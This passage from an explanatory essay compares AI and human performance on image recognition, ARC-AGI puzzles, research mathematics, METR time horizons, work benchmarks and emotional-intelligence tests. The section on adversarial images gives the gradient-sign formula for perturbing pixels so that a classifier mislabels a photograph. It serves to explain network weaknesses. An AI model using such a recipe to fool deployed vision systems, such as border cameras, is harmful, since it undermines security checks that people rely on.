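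Kurzweil planned to build an artificial neocortex from hidden Markov models, which infer a hidden sequence, such as the words somebody spoke, from noisy observations, such as the sounds. He had used them successfully in speech recognition and was unimpressed by neural networks. A deep neural network, one with many layers, is also hierarchical. Its early layers typically respond to edges and its later ones to parts of objects. But nobody assigns a pattern to each unit, and the network spreads what it learns about apples over many units, much as a language model does with facts. When the networks that changed the field classified a photograph, signals ran only from the image to the label, with nothing like the downward prompt for "E".

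### Recognising objects in photographs

Kurzweil's book came out in November 2012, a few weeks after a deep network won the ImageNet competition. Competitors trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. Each program then made five guesses about each new photograph, and the organisers counted an error if none was the right label. The winning network had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

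People get about 5% of this test wrong, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015), by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues. The estimate comes from one person, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who practised on 500 photographs, labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong. A second person, who practised less and labelled 258, got 12% wrong. More than a third of the human errors involved fine distinctions, such as between the 120 or so dog breeds among the categories. In about a quarter, the person had not realised that the right category was on the list.

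In February 2015, He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, whose subtitle announced that it surpassed human-level performance. The margin was 0.16 percentage points. With 1,500 photographs, the standard error of Karpathy's score is

√(0.051 × 0.949 ÷ 1,500) ≈ 0.57 percentage points,

so a different selection of photographs could easily have reversed the result. Another Microsoft network reached 3.57% by the end of the year, which was a clear win over Karpathy but still over only one person.

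A fairer comparison came five years later in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), for which Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people for the task. Only the newest networks matched the best of them. The researchers also tested the people and the networks on a second set of photographs, which some of the researchers had collected earlier by closely following the original method. The people did equally well on both sets, but every network did worse on the new one, including those that had matched the best people on the original.

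### Familiar objects in unfamiliar forms

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues measured this difference in range by showing people and networks the same altered pictures. Networks trained on one kind of visual noise recognised pictures with that noise better than people did, but failed on another kind that looks much the same to a person.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019) tested people and neural networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people chose one of the two objects, they picked the one that matched the shape 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, did so 22% of the time. It had learned to rely mostly on texture, which works well for identifying elephants in ordinary photographs.

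Larger networks and more training data have closed much of this gap. Dehghani and colleagues reported in 2023 that a Google network with 22 billion parameters relied on shape 87% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues had already found, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), that the best networks equalled or beat people on most of 17 sets of altered images. The human scores came from more than 85,000 trials with 90 participants.

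People and networks still made different mistakes. To measure this, the researchers compared how often two observers were both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. Suppose a person and a network each name 80% of the pictures correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree in this sense on

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of pictures. If they actually agree on 84%, they have covered half the distance from chance to perfect agreement, for a score of (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Two people scored higher with each other than a person did with a network, though networks trained on more images came closer. Different mistakes suggest a different mechanism, which the prediction allows. They also make it risky to assume that a network will cope with a case because people find it easy.

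*Adversarial images* are the extreme example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a simple recipe for making them in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*J*).

Here *x* is the list of pixel values and *J* is the network's penalty for error. The gradient ∇*J* shows whether raising or lowering each value increases the penalty. The attacker moves every value by the same tiny amount, *ε*, in the direction that increases it. In one example, a network labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After the change, it labelled the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although a person could see no difference.

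Tiny changes have such a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each change raises the network's score for "gibbon" by 0.0001, together they raise it by about 15.

Altered images can mislead people too. When Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people such images for less than a tenth of a second, the alterations increased their errors. With more time to look, people have little trouble. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) estimated that people would correctly label about 90% of small pictures under a standard type of attack, and that most of their errors would be on pictures that the attack had changed into something else. The best network in the study labelled 74% correctly. Because an attacker has to construct such images deliberately, a network's errors on them are a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary photographs.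 These errors matter much more where someone has a reason to fool the network, as with a border camera.

### Lines, blocks and mazes

Chatbots that accept pictures can now identify a plant or read an X-ray, but they have had trouble with simpler tasks. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 388 questions that need hardly any language or knowledge. The tasks include following a line through a tangle, counting stacked blocks and finding two identical figures. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered the full set. The table gives the average scores of the adults and of two leading models of the time.

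| Skill | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling fine details apart | 92.3% | 46.2% | 27.3% |
| Following lines and paths | 94.6% | 43.4% | 34.9% |
| Judging three-dimensional structure | 94.7% | 53.7% | 35.2% |
| Completing visual patterns | 97.8% | 53.9% | 54.9% |
| All questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

Adults counted the blocks correctly every time, but no model did so in more than 20.5% of attempts. Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The comparison with children is weaker than the one with adults, because the children all came from one school, with only 20 in each age group.

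In one question, three tangled lines connect pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini described a line as curving left, running along the bottom and then going up, but switched to a different line where two crossed. Chen and colleagues think models make such errors because they turn the picture into words, which cannot capture the exact shape of a curve. When the researchers asked image-generating models to draw the answers, the best model got 18.3% right overall and none of the mazes, so putting the picture into words is probably not the whole problem.

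Specialised training can remove a particular weakness. In *HueManity* (2025), Grover and colleagues hid pairs of characters in patterns of coloured dots, like those in tests for colour blindness. People read 95.6% of the harder pairs, while the best chatbot read only 3%. An ordinary image network trained on such patterns read 94.5%.

The BabyVision scores are from early 2026 and may already be out of date, because Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models. They still suggest why machines might learn this skill poorly from the human record. Children learn to follow a line with their eyes before they can read, and hardly anybody writes down how to do it.

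### Finding the rule in a puzzle

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test intelligence, which he defines as efficiency in learning new skills. A puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*).

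In a simple puzzle of this kind, the first example grid might contain a red square of four cells, a blue line of three and a green L of five, and its partner a row of five green cells. The rule could be "draw the L as a row" or "draw the largest shape as a row". In the second example, a blue L of three cells stands beside a yellow square of nine, and the partner is a row of nine yellow cells, which eliminates the first rule. The new grid contains a pink cross of five cells and a grey bar of four, so the answer is a row of five pink cells. Solving the puzzle requires seeing groups of cells as objects, counting the cells in each and dropping a guess that fails, but it requires no facts about the world.

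Training on more text barely helped with these puzzles. Developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). Two people who tried the hidden puzzles had scored 97% and 98%. Progress came from *test-time adaptation*, in which a system searches through possible solutions to each puzzle, or trains further on the puzzle's examples, before answering. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing power.

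ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules. In one, the solver must cut out a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0%, which Chollet and colleagues regard as no better than noise. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

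These scores are better than an ordinary person's. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public, but only 75% of individual attempts succeeded. The machines' results on this test therefore meet the standard of a competent adult, after rising from almost nothing in 14 months.

### Practice and price

Practice is one of two things that complicate the comparison. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, as Chollet said at the time. This was allowed because the test puzzles were hidden, but it gave the model practice that most people had not had. A developer can also generate thousands of similar puzzles and teach a model the kinds of rule that puzzle designers favour.

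Practice on puzzles can achieve a lot without general knowledge. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) cites a network with only 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 after being trained on puzzles rather than text. It beat language models trained on much of the web, which counts against the idea that holding human knowledge produces this ability. But the best scores come from models that started with pre-training, so that knowledge may still contribute.

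The Decoder considers it plausible, but unproven, that targeted training explains part of Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3, a later test made of interactive games. Opus 5's results on a private set of puzzle games are consistent with this explanation. It stated the hidden rules of one familiar type of game before making a move, but scored below its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

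The other complication is price. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost alongside score because ARC Prize considers solving problems with few resources part of intelligence. Cheap computing can also replace insight. In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the winner solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, but the entries combined solved 49%, mostly by trying huge numbers of possible programs.

The o3 preview scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle and 88% at $20,000, so spending a hundred times as much added 12 points. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) estimates that a person takes one or two minutes per puzzle, which costs $0.30 to $0.60 at median wages. It also fits a curve to published results on ARC-AGI-1. On that curve, each tenfold increase in cost adds about 15 points, and the paper concludes that reaching 100% would be prohibitively expensive.

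Such a curve describes the systems available at one time, and newer models soon moved it. The same survey lists Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 84.7% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.17 per puzzle, less than a thousandth of what o3 had cost for a lower score. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 at $15.72, while a system that tried several approaches and judged the results scored 72.9% at $38.99. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both tests at negligible cost.

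Falling prices make it less likely that the latest models succeed by exhaustive search. But they don't show where the ability came from, because a developer can make each later answer cheap by paying for extensive practice in advance.

### Learning from few examples

ImageNet's training set has about 1,200 photographs per category, while a child can often recognise a giraffe at the zoo after seeing one or two in a picture book. The gap is wider for language, where Llama 3 trained on at least 120,000 times as many words as a child hears.

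Some of that training is unnecessary for the skills children have. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) reports on a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear. On tests that were largely about grammar, the best entries beat some models trained on trillions of words. However, grammar appears in every sentence, while most of the facts in an encyclopedia would never appear in 100 million words.

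In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with what people said nearby. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the matching picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The result shows that a machine can learn some words from the kind of experience a child gets, even with far fewer hours of it.

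Machines can also learn a new pattern from a single example if they already know enough about similar ones. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) demonstrated this with handwritten characters. People and programs were given one character from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to find another copy of it among 20 characters. People made errors 4.5% of the time, a deep network 13.5%, and a program that represented each character as a series of pen strokes 3.3%. This last program had learned from other alphabets how strokes usually combine, and its designers had built in the idea of a stroke.

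In ARC puzzles, people and language models see the same few examples of each rule. The best models of 2026 learn new patterns from as few examples as people do, at least in coloured grids, but they may retain what they learn for less time. A person can often reuse a rule the next day, while a model with fixed parameters has to work it out again unless someone has saved its notes.

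## Problem solving

A chess player who recognises a position still has to find a good move. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, described a problem as a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted moves. Solving it means searching for a series of moves from the start to the goal.

Searching for a solution is difficult because the possibilities multiply. A driver planning a round trip through 15 places has about 44 billion routes (14!/2) to choose from. Newell and Simon found that people try only a few possibilities, which they choose using rules of thumb such as picking the move that most reduces the difference between the present state and the goal.

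Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) gives the example of a route Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003 for a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone with the data could add up its length, but proving that no shorter route existed took researchers another 14 months and the equivalent of 85 years of computing time on one computer.

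The Swedish route is a *well-defined* problem, because everyone agrees on what counts as a solution. Simon contrasted such problems with designing a house. The client may not know what she wants until she sees some sketches, so the architect has to work out the goal along with the design. Research and much paid work are like this.

### Working in steps

Language models became much better at well-defined problems when developers trained them by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Suppose someone asks such a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. Its reasoning might go like this:

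1. There are 25 numbers divisible by 4 and 16 divisible by 6, which makes 41.
2. To check the method, try it on the numbers from 1 to 12. It gives 3 + 2 = 5, but only 4, 6, 8 and 12 qualify, so the method is wrong.
3. It counted 12 twice, because 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6.
4. Eight numbers up to 100 are divisible by 12, so the answer is 41 − 8 = 33.

Attempts that include a check reach the right answer, 33, more often, so training that rewards this answer also makes checking more common. In the DeepSeek-R1 experiment, the model wrote longer answers as training went on and began to re-examine its own steps.

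In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder reported that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and that OpenAI said it had not trained the model specifically for the contest.

### From exam questions to open problems

FrontierMath, a set of tests from Epoch AI, is much harder. Its top level, Tier 4, consists of unpublished research-level mathematics problems. The best score on launch day in July 2025 was 6.25%, according to Manifold's prediction-market question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, which Epoch published after finding errors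 in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the earlier scores are not strictly comparable.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, along with their solutions. This access does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 55% of the problems OpenAI could not see and 25% of those it could see.

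Every Tier 4 problem had a known answer. To test models on unsolved problems, Epoch asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to choose 68 of the hardest and most interesting questions that Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Bloom included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

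Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other leading models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, which raised its total to five. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000. That is about $44,000 per problem solved, which is a better guide to the cost of solving such a problem because it includes the failed attempts. In August, OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of ten new results, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

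The Lean requirement makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the paper could simply cite. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. OpenAI released many of those solutions together.

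### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems.

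The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain serious errors.

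Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that it proves the announced theorem. Later in October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five physicists examined the claim and reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed.

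The Lean proof for an earlier result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, doesn't match the accompanying paper. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, whose team discovered the mismatch, still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that the paper for a claim about the fastest possible way to multiply matrices covers methods that use division, but the Lean proof does not.

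Formal checking has nevertheless confirmed major results. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude's help, and it runs to about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation. Three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's version, though Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that no full review by human mathematicians is on record.

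Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true as well as whether it is, and the machine-made proofs are much weaker at explaining why. The October manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding approximate solutions. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that she found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

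The new proofs give mixed evidence on the causal reading. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He suspects that the other half of the problem, which has no such groundwork, is still far from a solution. Experts told Scientific American that two of OpenAI's August results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. The models solved these problems partly by combining what people had already recorded. But the Unique Games proof rests on a construction that Moshkovitz described as completely new, so recombining old methods is probably not the whole explanation.

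### Measuring problems by the hour

Mathematical problems are hard to compare with ordinary work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses human working time as a common scale. A *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, had AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

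*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

A system that succeeds half the time is not very dependable, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. If *k* is 1, an 80% chance of success requires *t*/*h* = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, came close to this, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

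METR's 50% horizons rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The test has too few long tasks to measure strong models precisely. In the version METR introduced in January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. A strong model fails so few of them that one extra success can shift the estimate by hours. The estimate also depends on how the researchers fit the curve. When METR corrected its method in March 2026, the values for recent models fell by up to 20%.

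A model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily take over two days of someone's job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly scored automatically, while a colleague's work also has to fit in with everyone else's. In 2025 METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from real software projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was good enough to add to the project without further work. Much stronger models now exist, but code that passes the tests can still need more work before it is usable.

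### Games without instructions

METR tells the system what to do, but a player of ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that ARC Prize released in March 2026, has to find out. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a few possible actions, with no explanation of what the actions do or how to win. To finish a level, it must experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach that goal.

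ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions a person needs by the number the system uses, then squaring the result. If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the system needs 20, the system gets (10/20)² = 25% for that level. The best model at launch scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra got two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

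Both scores were for the same model. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* attributes the difference to the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and sends back its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness treats all developers' models the same way. The other harness let Astra use features OpenAI had designed for managing the context window. These probably helped it keep track of what it had already tried, which matters a great deal because the scoring penalizes every wasted action. A system would score only about 63% if it finished every level but took 26% more actions than a person, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that Astra failed a third of the levels.

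The standard harness is better for comparing models, but when comparing a machine with a person, it seems fair to let the machine use its own memory system, since people use theirs. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that a machine can work out an unstated goal, at least in a small world where the game signals success.

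### Research and paid work

Researchers have no such signal that they have finished. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two questions are too few to give a success rate, but in this experiment the agents could carry out research without producing findings that specialists would accept.

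Results on tests of paid work vary widely with the type of task. In OpenAI's GDPval (2025), models produce single documents, spreadsheets and other office work. The Remote Labor Index (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, uses whole projects that freelancers completed for pay, including animation, architecture and game design. The table also includes DAYJOB, Surge AI's test of tax work.

| Test | How a result passes | Best result |
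|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts who don't know which is which rate it at least as good as a professional's | 48% at launch in 2025; 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept it | 2.5% at launch in October 2025 |
| DAYJOB | It meets at least 95% of an expert marking scheme | 10.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 2026 |

GDPval supplies the instructions and background files, so someone has already defined much of the problem. A freelance project has more parts that can go wrong, and the first agents often delivered damaged files or unfinished work. The Remote Labor Index figure is a year old and probably understates what current systems can do. The DAYJOB figure is recent, but it uses a stricter pass mark than many clients would.

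Physical work lags further behind. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, AI systems controlled a robot through 50 long household tasks in a simulated home. The winner scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Outside simulation, the company Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, although it still made mistakes. A robot can't practise as quickly or easily as a program that does sums, because every attempt takes real time and somebody has to clean up after a spill before the robot can try again.

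### Why checking matters so much

Automatic checking helps machines both in training and when they work on a new problem. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a program can score millions of proofs or pieces of code. On a new problem, a checker lets a system turn many poor attempts into one good answer. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem each time it tries. The chance of at least one correct proof in 300 attempts is

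1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%,

and Lean can find it. If the model instead writes 300 business plans, the one good plan is hidden among 299 bad ones.

Laboratory science has the same difficulty. Anandkumar (2026) argues that the need to test ideas limits scientific progress more than a shortage of ideas does, so a machine that proposes many more hypotheses may only add to the testing. Even in mathematics, it takes experts to judge a proof written in ordinary language. In February 2026, OpenAI tried its model on ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. Scientific American reported that experts soon began to question several of the entrants' solutions that had at first looked credible.

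One view is that the gap will close through the methods that worked for mathematics and code. Developers already pay experts to write marking schemes and build simulated workplaces that score a model's work. The rise in GDPval scores from 48% to 83% in about six months supports this view, since human experts judge those tasks. So does ARC-AGI-3, where scores rose from almost nothing even though the test hides its rules and goals.

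The other interpretation is that open-ended work needs a different ability, to judge what is worth doing and when the result is good enough. Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 but passed DAYJOB less than half as often as Claude Sonnet 5.5, so skill at checkable problems evidently doesn't transfer proportionally to open-ended work. According to a summary by OpenAI, the mathematician Terence Tao and OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, agreed in March 2026 that AI helps most where results can be checked reliably, and that frontier research still depends on people to set goals.

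Machines may be starting to choose questions as well. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model itself posed some of the problems in the October manuscripts, because those problems were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can find new questions it can answer, which is easier than finding the ones that matter most.

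The first interpretation fits the evidence better for work that experts can grade consistently, such as tax returns, because their grades can be used as a training signal. It is less convincing for research, where it may take ten years to find out whether a question was a good choice, which is too long for most training runs. Machines already outperform specialists on some problems those specialists have worked on for decades. They cannot yet handle the range of work that a competent freelancer can, which includes taking a vague request, asking what the client wants and delivering something the client will pay for.

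## Emotional intelligence

A client who calls a draft "fine" may be disappointed with it, and a good freelancer will notice. In the interview *By 2029, computers will match human intelligence* (2013), Kurzweil described this kind of ability, understanding high-level emotions and responding to them appropriately, as "the most intelligent thing that we do". He also wants computers to be capable of being funny and loving, so that they can interact with people in helpful ways.

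The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed emotional intelligence as a distinct mental ability in 1990 and later divided it into four branches. Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (2016), in *The Ability Model of Emotional Intelligence*, describe the branches as:

1. *Perceiving emotions*, such as hearing that a friend's cheerful voice is forced.
2. *Using emotions to help thinking*, such as saving the proofreading for a gloomy afternoon, when mistakes stand out.
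3. *Understanding emotions*, such as knowing that an apology can turn anger into satisfaction.
4. *Managing emotions*, in oneself and in others, such as cooling down before answering a rude email, or calming the person who sent it.

A machine without emotions cannot use them to help it think, and has none of its own to manage. Kurzweil's definition of emotional intelligence requires neither ability, so such a machine could meet his definition without meeting the psychologists' definition.

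Researchers measure emotional intelligence either with ability tests, which score people's answers to problems, or with self-report questionnaires, in which people rate their own skills and personality. Noba's *Emotional Intelligence* attributes the choice to a disagreement about whether emotional intelligence is a set of mental abilities or a mixture of traits and perceived skills. Mayer and colleagues favour ability tests because people judge their own intelligence poorly, and their ratings partly reflect self-confidence and wishful thinking. Questionnaires are even less useful for language models, because a model can write "I am a good listener" whatever its abilities, since people often write such sentences.

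*Tool or Companion?* distinguishes *cognitive empathy*, understanding what someone else feels, from *affective empathy*, sharing the feeling. A paramedic, for example, can recognise a patient's panic without feeling it. Tests of language models measure cognitive empathy. Whether a machine must also feel something to match human emotional intelligence is a separate question.

### Tests with right answers

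The most thorough comparison is Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro's *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025). They gave five ability tests to six language models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The human scores came from earlier studies in which 112 to 200 students, university staff or online workers took each test.

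In a typical question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses which of five emotions Alfonso most likely feels. The correct answer is relief. The table gives the average scores.

| Test | Task | Source of the right answers | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in a difficult situation | Experts' judgement | 78% | 52% |
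| STEU | Choose the emotion a situation would cause, or the cause of an emotion | A theory of what causes each emotion | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions in a longer story | Theory and data on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose two thoughts you would have in an upsetting situation at work | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
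| GECo Management | Choose what you would do about someone else's emotion at work | A theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

Overall, the models averaged 81% and the people 56%. All six models beat the human average by more than one standard deviation.

Part of this gap may come from the wording of the questions. The two GECo tests ask people what they would think or do, and an honest person may admit that he would blame his boss. A model has no boss, so it can choose the textbook answer. On GECo Regulation, choosing both adaptive thoughts earns one point and choosing one earns half a point, so random choices would average 50%. The human score of 56% is barely higher, which suggests that the test measures people's habits as well as their knowledge. Without the two GECo tests, the models still lead by about 80% to 60%.

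The models may also have seen some of the questions during training. All the questions in STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends are public, and Schlegel and colleagues don't discuss whether they were in the training data. The questions in the two GECo tests are copyrighted, yet the models had their largest lead on those tests. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although the wording problem also affects the GECo scores.

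ChatGPT-4 could also write new tests. It produced 105 scenarios with answers, and human raters judged that 88% did not closely resemble any original scenario. When 467 people took both versions, average difficulty was statistically equivalent, and scores on the two versions correlated at 0.46. Difficulty differed more on individual tests. People scored 93% on ChatGPT's version of STEM and 69% on the original, but 47% on its version of GEMOK-Blends and 68% on the original. A low score may mean that the questions are hard or that ChatGPT's answers are wrong.

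These results support the causal reading better than most of the evidence on problem solving does. Novels, advice columns and psychology textbooks are full of explanations of why someone feels hurt, and general-purpose models trained on such text can apply those explanations to invented people. But the tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and their correct answers come largely from theories in those textbooks. A high score shows that a model's answers match those of Western psychologists on short written stories in which the writer has already picked out the relevant facts.

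The tests also cover only the understanding and managing branches. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* tested perception too. ChatGPT-4 performed about as well as people at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, while Google's Bard did no better than guessing. On a written test of emotional awareness, both scored 97, compared with averages of 56 for French men and 59 for French women. So a model could write perceptively about feelings yet be unable to recognise them in a face.

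### What other people believe

Knowing what someone believes often helps us understand why she is upset. If Anna thinks her friends have forgotten her birthday, she may be sad even though they are hiding in the next room with a cake. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people *theory of mind*.

The standard test is the *false-belief task*, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. A child watches someone put an object in one place and leave. Somebody else then moves it, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. To answer correctly, the child must distinguish what that person believes from what is true. Most children can do this by about age five.

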